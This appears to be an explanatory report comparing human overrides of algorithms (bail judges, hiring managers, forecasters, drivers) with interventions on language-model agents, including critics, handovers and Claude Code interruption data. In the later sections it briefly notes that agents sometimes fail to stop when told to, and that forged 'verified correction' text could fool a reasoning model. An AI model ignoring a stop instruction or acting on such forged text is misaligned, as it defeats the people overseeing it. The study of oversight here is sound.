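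Regulation No. 157 restricts the form of the driver's input and, when it allows suppression, the input's effect. This makes it the most exposed to the MAX problem, because the system that may be mistaken also controls whether the human's correction takes effect. Suppose a car fails to detect a lorry stopped ahead and wrongly detects a vehicle in the next lane. The driver swerves to avoid the lorry, and the car resists the steering input. The regulation states that a single perception malfunction "should not induce hazardous event", and manufacturers must demonstrate how they meet this requirement. It does not specifically require a second, independent sensor to confirm the danger before the car suppresses an input.

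The FAA required limits on MCAS, the software that can automatically push the 737 MAX's nose down, before letting the plane fly again in 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each event, and never pushes the nose down so far that the pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the column. A carmaker could apply the same limits to a system that resists the driver's steering, by requiring a second sensor to confirm the danger, ending the resistance after a second or two, and keeping it weak enough that a determined driver can still turn the wheel.

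## Judges, hiring managers and forecasters who overruled an algorithm

A bail judge who ignores a risk score, or a manager who ignores a hiring test, makes a single decision rather than taking over a task in progress, so these overrides only loosely resemble a driver's takeover. But researchers have measured how often they make results worse. Most of the bail judges they studied would have done better to follow the algorithm, as would the hiring managers who often overruled it. Sales forecasters' overrides had mixed results.

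### The outcome that nobody sees

When a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing before trial, the override does harm if she would have stayed out of trouble and come back to court, but nobody will ever find out whether she would have. If the judge instead releases a man whom the algorithm would have detained, and the police arrest him again, the court has a record of the mistake.

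Researchers can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have had a good reason to detain them. They also can't replay the case in a simulation, as Waymo does with a drive. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) show that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all the detained defendants would have behaved well or all would have behaved badly.

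The researchers narrowed this range by using the way the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, and each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The share of those defendants who get into trouble is therefore close to what it would be if every low-scoring defendant were released. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers plot the share who get into trouble against the share released for each judge, fit a line and extend it to 100% released.

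Repeating this for different score cutoffs gives the results the algorithm would have had at different levels of strictness. The comparison is then between a judge who releases 80% of defendants and an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. Equal release rates matter because a judge may agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest and override it only because she is stricter than its designers.

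### Bail judges and a risk score

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age and criminal record, and it recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The researchers counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

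About 90% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing defendants at random, though this figure is less certain (standard error 14 percentage points). On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct. So the people they jailed were, on average, less risky than the people they released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free to commit it.

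The 90% is the share of judges, not the share of overrides that did harm. In 1,000 cases, the judges release about 830 people and override about 180 recommendations. A rise of 2.4 percentage points among those released means about 20 more people commit misconduct, or a net increase of roughly one for every nine overrides. Some overrides prevented misconduct, but the net figure does not show how many.

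The law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may have cared about something else, such as preventing violence. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) report a randomised trial of another risk score, in which a judge saw the score's recommendations in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made the decisions less accurate. The 90% figure therefore may not apply to other courts or scores.

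### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers also rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays mattered because the firms paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days.

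For each person a manager hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who was not hired. Suppose ten applicants rated green and five rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. Six greens were passed over for the yellow, so there are six exceptions. Hiring all five yellows would have produced the maximum of 50, so the exception rate is six out of 50, or 12%. The actual average was 22%, and rates varied widely among the 445 managers.

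Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Where Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour, they found no sign that these hires were more productive, so higher output probably didn't make up for the shorter stays.

The researchers could also observe some of the missing outcomes, because firms sometimes hired a rejected applicant in a later month. Greens passed over for reds stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows passed over for reds stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed 4% longer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

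This evidence is weaker than the bail study's because applicants were not randomly assigned to managers. The data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined an offer would appear to have made an exception. The results held in the subset of cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely.

### Forecasters who adjusted the computer's figures

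Companies that forecast sales can check every override by comparing the software's forecast and the human's with actual sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, human adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy, and lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

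*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the research, covers 7,405 adjustments at those three companies, all manufacturers. Forecasters moved the forecast in the wrong direction 31.6% of the time, which always makes it worse. In 39.5% of cases they moved it in the right direction but stopped short of actual sales, which always makes it better. In the other 28.9% they overshot, which can make it better or worse. Between 31.6% and 60.5% of the adjustments therefore made the forecast worse.

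| Adjustments at the three manufacturers | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction, smaller adjustments | 45% | 37% |
| Wrong direction, larger adjustments | 26% | 21% |
| Average error before → after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Median error before → after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |

Upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the average error, which suggests that a minority of very large overestimates caused most of the increase. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) blame optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They suggest that large adjustments do better than small ones because making them takes nerve, so forecasters wait until they have a strong reason, such as a planned promotion. Some forecasters seemed to make small adjustments to show they were doing their job.

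Together, the forecasters' adjustments cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. If they had made only the downward adjustments, the average error across the same forecasts would have fallen by about 9 points.

An override can look like a mistake when the human is pursuing a different goal from the algorithm's. At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that its forecasters were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, which is more than they expected to sell.

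### Private information and good overrides

People can improve on an algorithm when they have relevant information that it lacks, which economists call private information. For example, a forecaster may know about a promotion, or a judge may know that a defendant needs treatment for addiction.

About 10% of the bail judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group and found that both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Experience and politics made no measurable difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

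To find out whether private information explained the gap, the researchers trained a separate model to predict each group's decisions from only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models' decisions would have led to almost the same misconduct rates, so the groups were using those facts in similar ways. But the stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the private information seems to have helped the stronger judges and misled the weaker ones.

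Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is very useful for predicting risk. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

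The division is imprecise because the estimates for individual judges are noisy. The stronger group includes every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some judges in it probably did worse.

Private information can also help people catch a faulty algorithm. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them software that scores each case from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a case it labelled high-risk. A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculates what the scores should have been and compares them with the staff's decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals.

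Staff dismissed 34% of all the cases with a high-risk label, but 43% of those in which the label was an error. They also noticed when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were apparently right to do so, because social workers offered services in more than half of the underscored cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated.

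The staff had heard the calls and could look up the correct data in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer staff would do as well. The staff investigated 57% of the cases that the software had wrongly labelled as high-risk. In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the software should have displayed, and even a correctly calculated score can overstate or understate the danger to a child.

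### Experts who overrule newer systems

Most of these algorithms are simple by current standards, and a better algorithm is harder to improve on. When Angelova and colleagues compared the bail judges with a machine-learning model instead of the points system, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found much the same pattern as earlier research. Forecasters' adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products, and upward adjustments were more likely to do harm than downward ones. The paper found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information that the software lacked.

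Results were more favourable in child protection. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in which staff saw an algorithm's predictions while deciding which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, although staff did not follow the predictions mechanically. The researchers project from the data that staff and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

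The medical studies that Angelova and colleagues cite are older, and their findings conflict. A 2021 study found that most of doctors' departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not justified by measurable differences between patients. A 2022 study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. Both studies concerned guidelines, not AI systems. A 2023 study tested AI predictions and found that they helped radiologists make correct decisions only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background. None of these results shows how often a doctor who overrules a current AI system is right.

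*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Ben-Michael and Greiner also found that a large language model made less accurate decisions about cash bail than their judge did. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a current one might do better.

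## Experiments that corrected language-model agents in mid-task

Researchers can run a software agent on the same task twice and interrupt only one of the runs, a comparison that is impossible with a bail hearing. Vasudev and colleagues did this with three agents and three sets of tasks. The interruptions came from a second model, not a person, and mostly did harm. Other researchers have since found interventions that do more good than harm, usually by choosing the moment or the kind of help more carefully.

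### A critic that interrupted agents

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. It learned from 7,636 steps of earlier runs and the final result of each run. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that 94% of the time it gave a higher failure score to a random step from a failing run than to a random step from a successful one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

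When the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, the system intervened with either a rollback or a warning. In a rollback, it undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again. In a warning, it left the action in place but told the agent that the action might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. Each task allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities corrected for overconfidence, for a total of four versions.

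The agents ran on the models Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They answered 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several documents, and did 30 tasks from GAIA, which involve searching the web and using tools. They also did 202 simulated household chores from ALFWorld, in which they read descriptions of rooms and type commands. The table shows how often they succeeded, averaged over two or three runs of each task.

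| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Best of the four versions | Worst of the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
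| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version of the intervention raised any agent's success rate on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax's fell by at least 25 points on both, far too much to be chance. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed without intervention, they did slightly better with some versions. The largest gain was 2.8 points, but the evidence for it is weak. If the intervention had no effect, a gain that large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time, and the researchers' correction for testing four versions requires a figure below 1.25%.

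Intervention did not help even when the model failed most tasks on its own. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks alone and did even worse with the critic. In another test, Qwen had to fix software bugs in a single attempt, without running the code, and succeeded 10% of the time. Rollbacks cut this to 7.8% and warnings left it unchanged. A second attempt gave the model no new information, so the recovery rate was close to zero.

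### Correct answers that agents abandoned

Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first step or two, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man". The Qwen agent immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". In the run with the critic, which intervened three times, the agent eventually answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling.

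Interventions also triggered more interventions. When asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, so the agent ran a search. The critic then intervened over the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax left 3.3% of the HotPotQA questions unanswered on its own and 46.1% with interventions. That increase is larger than the drop in its success rate, so unanswered questions could account for the entire drop.

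The critic was hardly better than chance at deciding when to interrupt. On HotPotQA with rollbacks, Qwen succeeded 51% of the time when the critic decided when to interrupt and 49% when the researchers interrupted equally often but at random. The test had 100 questions, so chance could explain the two-point gap. Raising the critic's threshold to 70% increased Qwen's success rate to 54%, still below the 57% it achieved without interruptions.

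The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, but AUROC measures only how well a critic ranks steps by risk, not how many false alarms it raises at a particular threshold. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, 78 received at least three interventions, although only 42 would have failed without them. So at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded anyway were interrupted three times or more. Some of those interruptions followed from earlier ones, but the first in each run was a false alarm. The experiment shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee useful interventions, but it is weaker evidence about critics that seldom raise false alarms.

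Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps. That advice suits agents that often get the answer immediately, but may be bad for agents that usually fail. On HotPotQA, a rule that allowed interventions only after step 5 gave a success rate of 53%, slightly better than the critic's 51%. On ALFWorld, late interventions eliminated Qwen's gain. Qwen succeeded 5.8% of the time without intervention, 5.8% with late warnings and 4.3% with late rollbacks.

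Another option is to tie the intervention to an event. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a system that gives a coding agent planning advice once, just before its first edit to the source code, whether or not anything looks wrong.

### A pilot test with 50 tasks

Before using a critic, Vasudev and colleagues suggest running 50 to 100 tasks with and without it to estimate the failure rate p, the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d. Their pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks gave p = 89%, r = 12% and d = 56%. The break-even failure rate is:

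p* = d/(r + d) = 0.56/0.68 = 82%

The agent failed more often than that, so the formula predicts a gain:

change in success rate = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

The predicted gain of 4.5 points is close to the 4.7 points that rollbacks achieved in the pilot, but this isn't evidence for the formula, because the formula only rearranges the counts used to calculate the three rates. The full set of 202 tasks is a better test. On that set, Qwen failed 94.2% of the time without intervention. With the pilot's r and d, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points, but the best version gained only 2.8.

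Small numbers are probably part of the reason. If the researchers ran each pilot task three times, the percentages correspond to 150 runs, of which 16 succeeded without the critic and nine of those 16 failed with it. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 33% to 77%, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from 73% to 87%. For an agent that failed 80% of the time, this pilot could not have shown whether the critic would help. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks, by contrast, will fail only two or three out of 50, too few to estimate r.

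The paper's estimates of r and d for the other two benchmarks are less trustworthy. For GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA together, Vasudev and colleagues count 58 rescued runs and 13 spoiled ones, which would be a large net gain. But none of the four versions raised GLM's success rate on either benchmark, so the success rates in the table are better evidence than these estimates.

### The most that perfect prediction could gain

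Vasudev and colleagues estimate that on HotPotQA, rollbacks would add 7.7 points to Qwen's success rate, 4.7 to GLM's and 4.0 to MiniMax's if the critic intervened only in runs that would have failed. These gains are small because a rollback rarely rescues a failing run. A more accurate critic would avoid disrupting runs that would have succeeded, but its rollbacks would be no more likely to rescue failing ones.

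Running every task twice and keeping the better result has more potential, because nobody interrupts either run. With a perfect judge, this would add 11.0 points for Qwen and MiniMax and 6.7 for GLM. The critic was much worse than that. When one run had succeeded and the other had failed, it picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. Running the task twice also doubles the cost, and it works only if the runs have no effect on the outside world until somebody chooses between them, so it wouldn't work for an agent that emails customers during the task.

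### Predicting what an intervention will achieve

*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, distinguishes detecting that an agent is in a bad state from selecting a response that helps. For *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents up to a chosen point in a task, then tried letting the agent continue, having an expert take over, and quitting. Among the ALFWorld cases where failure looked most likely, expert takeover was the best option in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, because the expert couldn't save the task either. The risk of failure was similar in both groups, so a critic that measures only that risk can't be used to choose between takeover and quitting.

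Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller to predict the results of intervening, and compared it on 300 new ALFWorld tasks with a controller trained to predict the risk of failure. The agents used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the much stronger GPT-5.4 finished any task that a controller handed over.

| When GPT-5.4 took over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
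| When failure looked likely | 48% | 37% |
| When a handover looked worthwhile | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

Handing over a third of the tasks worked better than handing over all of them, so the small models must have completed some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed. Both controllers could also signal the agent to quit, and Zhang and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from quitting at better times. This kind of handover resembles a human takeover more closely than a rollback does, because the agent that started the task doesn't finish it.

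The quality of the agent's information also affects whether an intervention helps. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted an ALFWorld agent a quarter of the way through its task. In some runs, they had just replaced its view of the room with one from two actions earlier. They then continued each run in two copies and made the agent look around again in one of them. Across 106 tasks, looking again rescued 17 runs and spoiled 10 when the agent's information was out of date, but rescued 2 and spoiled 6 when it was correct.

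With correct information, the agent completed 93 of the 106 tasks on its own. Interrupting it spoiled 6 of those 93 successes (d = 6.5%) and rescued 2 of the 13 failures (r = 15%). At those rates, interruption breaks even when the agent alone fails about 30% of the time. This agent failed only 12% of the time, so interrupting it did net harm.

This also casts doubt on how far the ALFWorld result of Vasudev and colleagues applies. Their Qwen agent failed 94% of its household tasks, but it was limited to 15 actions. Xiao and colleagues allowed 64 actions and used a larger Qwen model. They also counted only tasks long enough to interrupt, so the two failure rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that the agents in the earlier experiment failed so often partly because of their setup. The same interventions might have made a better-equipped agent perform worse.

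Asking the agent to reconsider without rechecking its information did the most harm. When that information was correct, the request caused the agent to fail a net ten more of the 67 tasks, an increase of 15 percentage points. When the information was out of date, the request hardly helped.

In a test with outdated information, looking again rescued ten tasks. A version in which the agent looked but never saw the result rescued eight of the same ten, so the new information was not the main reason that looking again worked. Perhaps the extra step was enough to make a stuck agent try a different path, which would also explain how it could disrupt an agent that was doing well.

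Xiao and colleagues also built a program that made the agent look again only when the program predicted a benefit. Over 300 runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. It never interrupted an agent whose information was correct.

The best response can be simple. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) compares ways of interrupting a robot that an AI model controls. In 972 pairs of runs, making the robot retreat and then handing control back raised its success rate by 14.9 points when a monitor chose the moment and by 15.3 points when a timer did. A trained corrector raised it by 13.5 points. On a smaller set of runs, pausing the arm made almost no difference. A planner that took over at every alarm and never returned control lowered the success rate by about 15 points, although incomplete records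 make that figure unreliable.

Researchers can rarely replay a task from the same point outside a simulation, because a real customer will not have the same conversation twice. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, use a method that doesn't require replays. Each time an agent proposes an action, such as cancelling an order, the method randomly selects whether somebody reviews the action first. After many tasks, they can compare final outcomes with and without review for each type of action. In a simulated shop, reviews raised the success rate for several kinds of order handling. In a second set of tasks, the effect depended on the agent and on what it was trying to do. A company could use this method to find out which actions its human reviewers should check.

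### New instructions in the middle of a task

A person who interrupts an agent often has facts to give it about the task, which the critic's warnings did not contain. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use such information. They interrupted models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering mathematics and programming problems. Some interruptions corrected a detail of the problem, some asked the model to hurry, and others stopped the reasoning and demanded an answer.

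Corrections reduced accuracy by up to 60%, and late corrections reduced it most. The models often treated the correction as a possible mistake and kept solving the original problem, which the researchers call "self-doubt". The researchers then added a few sentences, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on easier mathematics problems and reduced it on harder ones. But it could also make the model easier to fool, because an attacker could add the same sentences to a forged correction.

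Requests to hurry made little difference on easy problems. On hard ones, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which cut accuracy by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this "panic", and it occurred in 52.8% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 30.7% with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. When the researchers cut the reasoning off early, the models were less accurate and sometimes continued reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times longer.

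Most of these models were open-weight and from 2025, because commercial providers don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning while it is running. The researchers imitated the set-up with GPT-5.4-Mini by turning off its internal reasoning and asking it to reason in its visible answer. The same three problems appeared, but this is weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

Stronger models have coped better with new instructions in web tasks. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave agents requests that were incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and sent a correction 60% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of 165 tasks when the correction supplied a missing detail, and 13% when no correction was sent. This comparison makes the interruption look better than it was, because an agent without the correction was working towards the wrong goal.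 A third set of runs, with the full request from the start, would have shown how much receiving the detail late reduced the completion rate.

The corrections also caused some runs to fail. Opus got the right result in 22 tasks without the missing detail, but failed one of them when the user supplied it. Mistral-Large-3, a weaker model, failed 5 of 14. When the user instead withdrew an unnecessary condition, Opus failed 6 of the 50 tasks it got right without that correction, and Mistral failed 10 of 21. These fractions only approximate how often the corrections caused failure, because some of the uncorrected runs probably succeeded by luck.

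The best time for a correction depended on the model. Opus completed 47% of tasks when the missing detail came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 30% to 24% over the same range. The paper reports a similar fall for Claude Haiku 4.5, but three of Haiku's four scores are identical to DeepSeek's, even in the breakdown by website, probably because of a copying error.

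Late corrections are harder for an agent to follow because it has already acted on the old instructions. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times across Pittsburgh when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old address in the route planner, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent changed the address and recalculated the route.

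A model's training may matter as much as its size. *SteerSearch* (2026) found that models trained to search for the answer to a fixed question did worse when the same question arrived in pieces while they were working.

### How far this applies to human reviewers

A human reviewer who knows that a customer has moved house can give the agent the new address, as the users did in the experiment by Zou and colleagues. A reviewer who only feels uneasy and types "are you sure?" is doing much the same as the critic, and can expect similar results. A longer message does not necessarily help. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with a longer explanation written by the agent's own model, which had no information that the agent lacked. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

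People may also interrupt less often than the critic, which intervened more than twice per task before the researchers corrected its overconfidence. A reviewer who intervened only for serious mistakes would probably have a much lower disruption rate, but one who reacted to every visible error might not, since the agents that Duan and colleagues studied corrected about half of their errors without help.

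In the experiment by Vasudev and colleagues, larger models did not consistently handle interruptions better, and MiniMax, which lost the most, is a large model. But models that are more capable, not just larger, fail less often, which leaves fewer runs for a correction to fix. They may also handle corrections better, as Opus did, which lowers d and therefore the break-even rate. Their tasks are also longer. Most of the harm on HotPotQA came from interrupting an agent that already had the answer, which can't happen in the first minute of a programming job that takes hours. But interrupting such a job near the end could waste more work.

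Finally, a failure in these experiments meant only a wrong answer or an unfinished chore, whereas an agent about to delete a company's records could do much more harm. If each failure were a hundred times as bad as a spoiled run, then with the r and d from the ALFWorld pilot, interrupting an agent would be justified at a failure rate of about 4.5%, instead of 82%.

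## How people take over and stop software agents

In those experiments, researchers and programs decided when to interrupt the agent. People who supervise agents in their own work interrupt less often, and usually do so to correct the agent or tell it something it doesn't know. It is hard to tell whether these interruptions improve the result, because records of real use don't show how the same task would have gone without them. Stopping an agent altogether is riskier in some ways, because a half-finished task can be worse than one that never began. Agents also sometimes fail to stop when told to.

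### Taking over from a web agent

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with an agent in their web browsers. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choosing. The agent ran on GPT-4o and highlighted each click or entry before making it. Users could let it go ahead, pause it, or take over at any point and hand control back later. The researchers call the 400 recordings CowCorpus.

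According to the paper, the agent took 2,748 steps and the humans took 1,476, or 35% of the total. But its averages per task imply only about 500 human steps, or 16%. The lower figure fits better with the paper's other statistics, such as the time people spent in control.

Many takeovers corrected a mistake or freed an agent that was repeating itself. Others happened because the user's request had left something out. For example, people who asked for toothpaste often didn't think to name a brand until they saw the agent heading for the wrong one. Users also took over when the agent couldn't handle a web page. Sometimes they took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they might be unable to undo, particularly in tasks they had already repeated because of errors. These early takeovers are the most likely to be unnecessary, because an agent that failed on the first attempt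 may succeed on the second.

Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four styles. They named one style "takeover", although hands-on and collaborative users also took control. The handback rate is the share of a user's takeovers after which the agent took at least one more step.

| Style | When users stepped in | Handback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, usually late in the task | Low |
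| Hands-on | Often, fairly late | Medium |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | Too few takeovers to matter |
| Collaborative | Selectively, earlier in the task | High |

The paper describes these rates only as low, medium or high. Someone who steps in just before the end has little left to hand back, so a low rate does not necessarily mean the user had stopped trusting the agent. The four styles come from 20 people, an average of five per style, so other groups of users might divide differently.

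The researchers then trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. The best model was right on 85.3% of 251 test steps. But users intervened at only 37 of those steps, so a program that never predicted an intervention would have scored the same. The paper's detailed rates imply that the best model caught 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, caught 16 but raised about 59 false alarms.

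Guo and colleagues built such predictions into the browser agent so that it asked for help only when it predicted the user would step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier version. Only four of them had used both versions, and the ratings measured satisfaction, not task outcomes. A model trained this way learns to predict when people intervene, even though they may not intervene at the right times.

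CowCorpus cannot show how often takeovers did harm, because nobody ran the same tasks with the agent alone. Participants could also attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the recordings probably contain too few cases in which someone took over and spoiled the task.

### How often people interrupt coding agents

Much larger records exist for agents that write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted 5% of its turns (a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

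A typical session has about four turns of around ten actions each, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If every turn were equally likely to be interrupted, new users would interrupt at least once in 19% of sessions and experienced users in 31%, an average of 0.2 to 0.4 interruptions per session. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues built intervened more often, so its disruption rate is probably a poor guide to what these users do.

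*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar interruption rate in nearly 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, about ten times as many, they let it finish and then objected to its work, for example by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. Most of these sessions also came from Claude Code, which may explain the similarity in interruption rates.

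Experienced users may interrupt more because they check less beforehand. New users let Claude Code act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users do so in more than 40%. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, but someone who has turned off permission requests has to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, so their higher rate of interruption is not a sign that they interrupt needlessly.

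Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Users most often interrupt an agent to correct it with new facts, which is encouraging because such a correction can rescue a task when a vague warning cannot. Interrupting an agent because it is slow is riskier. It saves time if the agent is stuck, but wastes work if the agent was about to finish.

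*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 people in which developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. The 12 experienced users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) often struggled to intervene at the right level of detail. A developer may want to undo one decision but keep the 20 good ones that followed it.

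The user's expertise seems to matter when a session runs into trouble. Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success, such as passing tests, in 15% of troubled sessions with expert users and 4% of those with novices. Novices gave up without a line of code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures do not prove that experts intervene better, because Claude judged each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session in which the corrections went well could therefore make the user look more expert.

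### Dangerous commands that people approved

People also fail to override agents when they should. Claude Code used to ask permission before each action by default, and users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspected that many users had stopped reading them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

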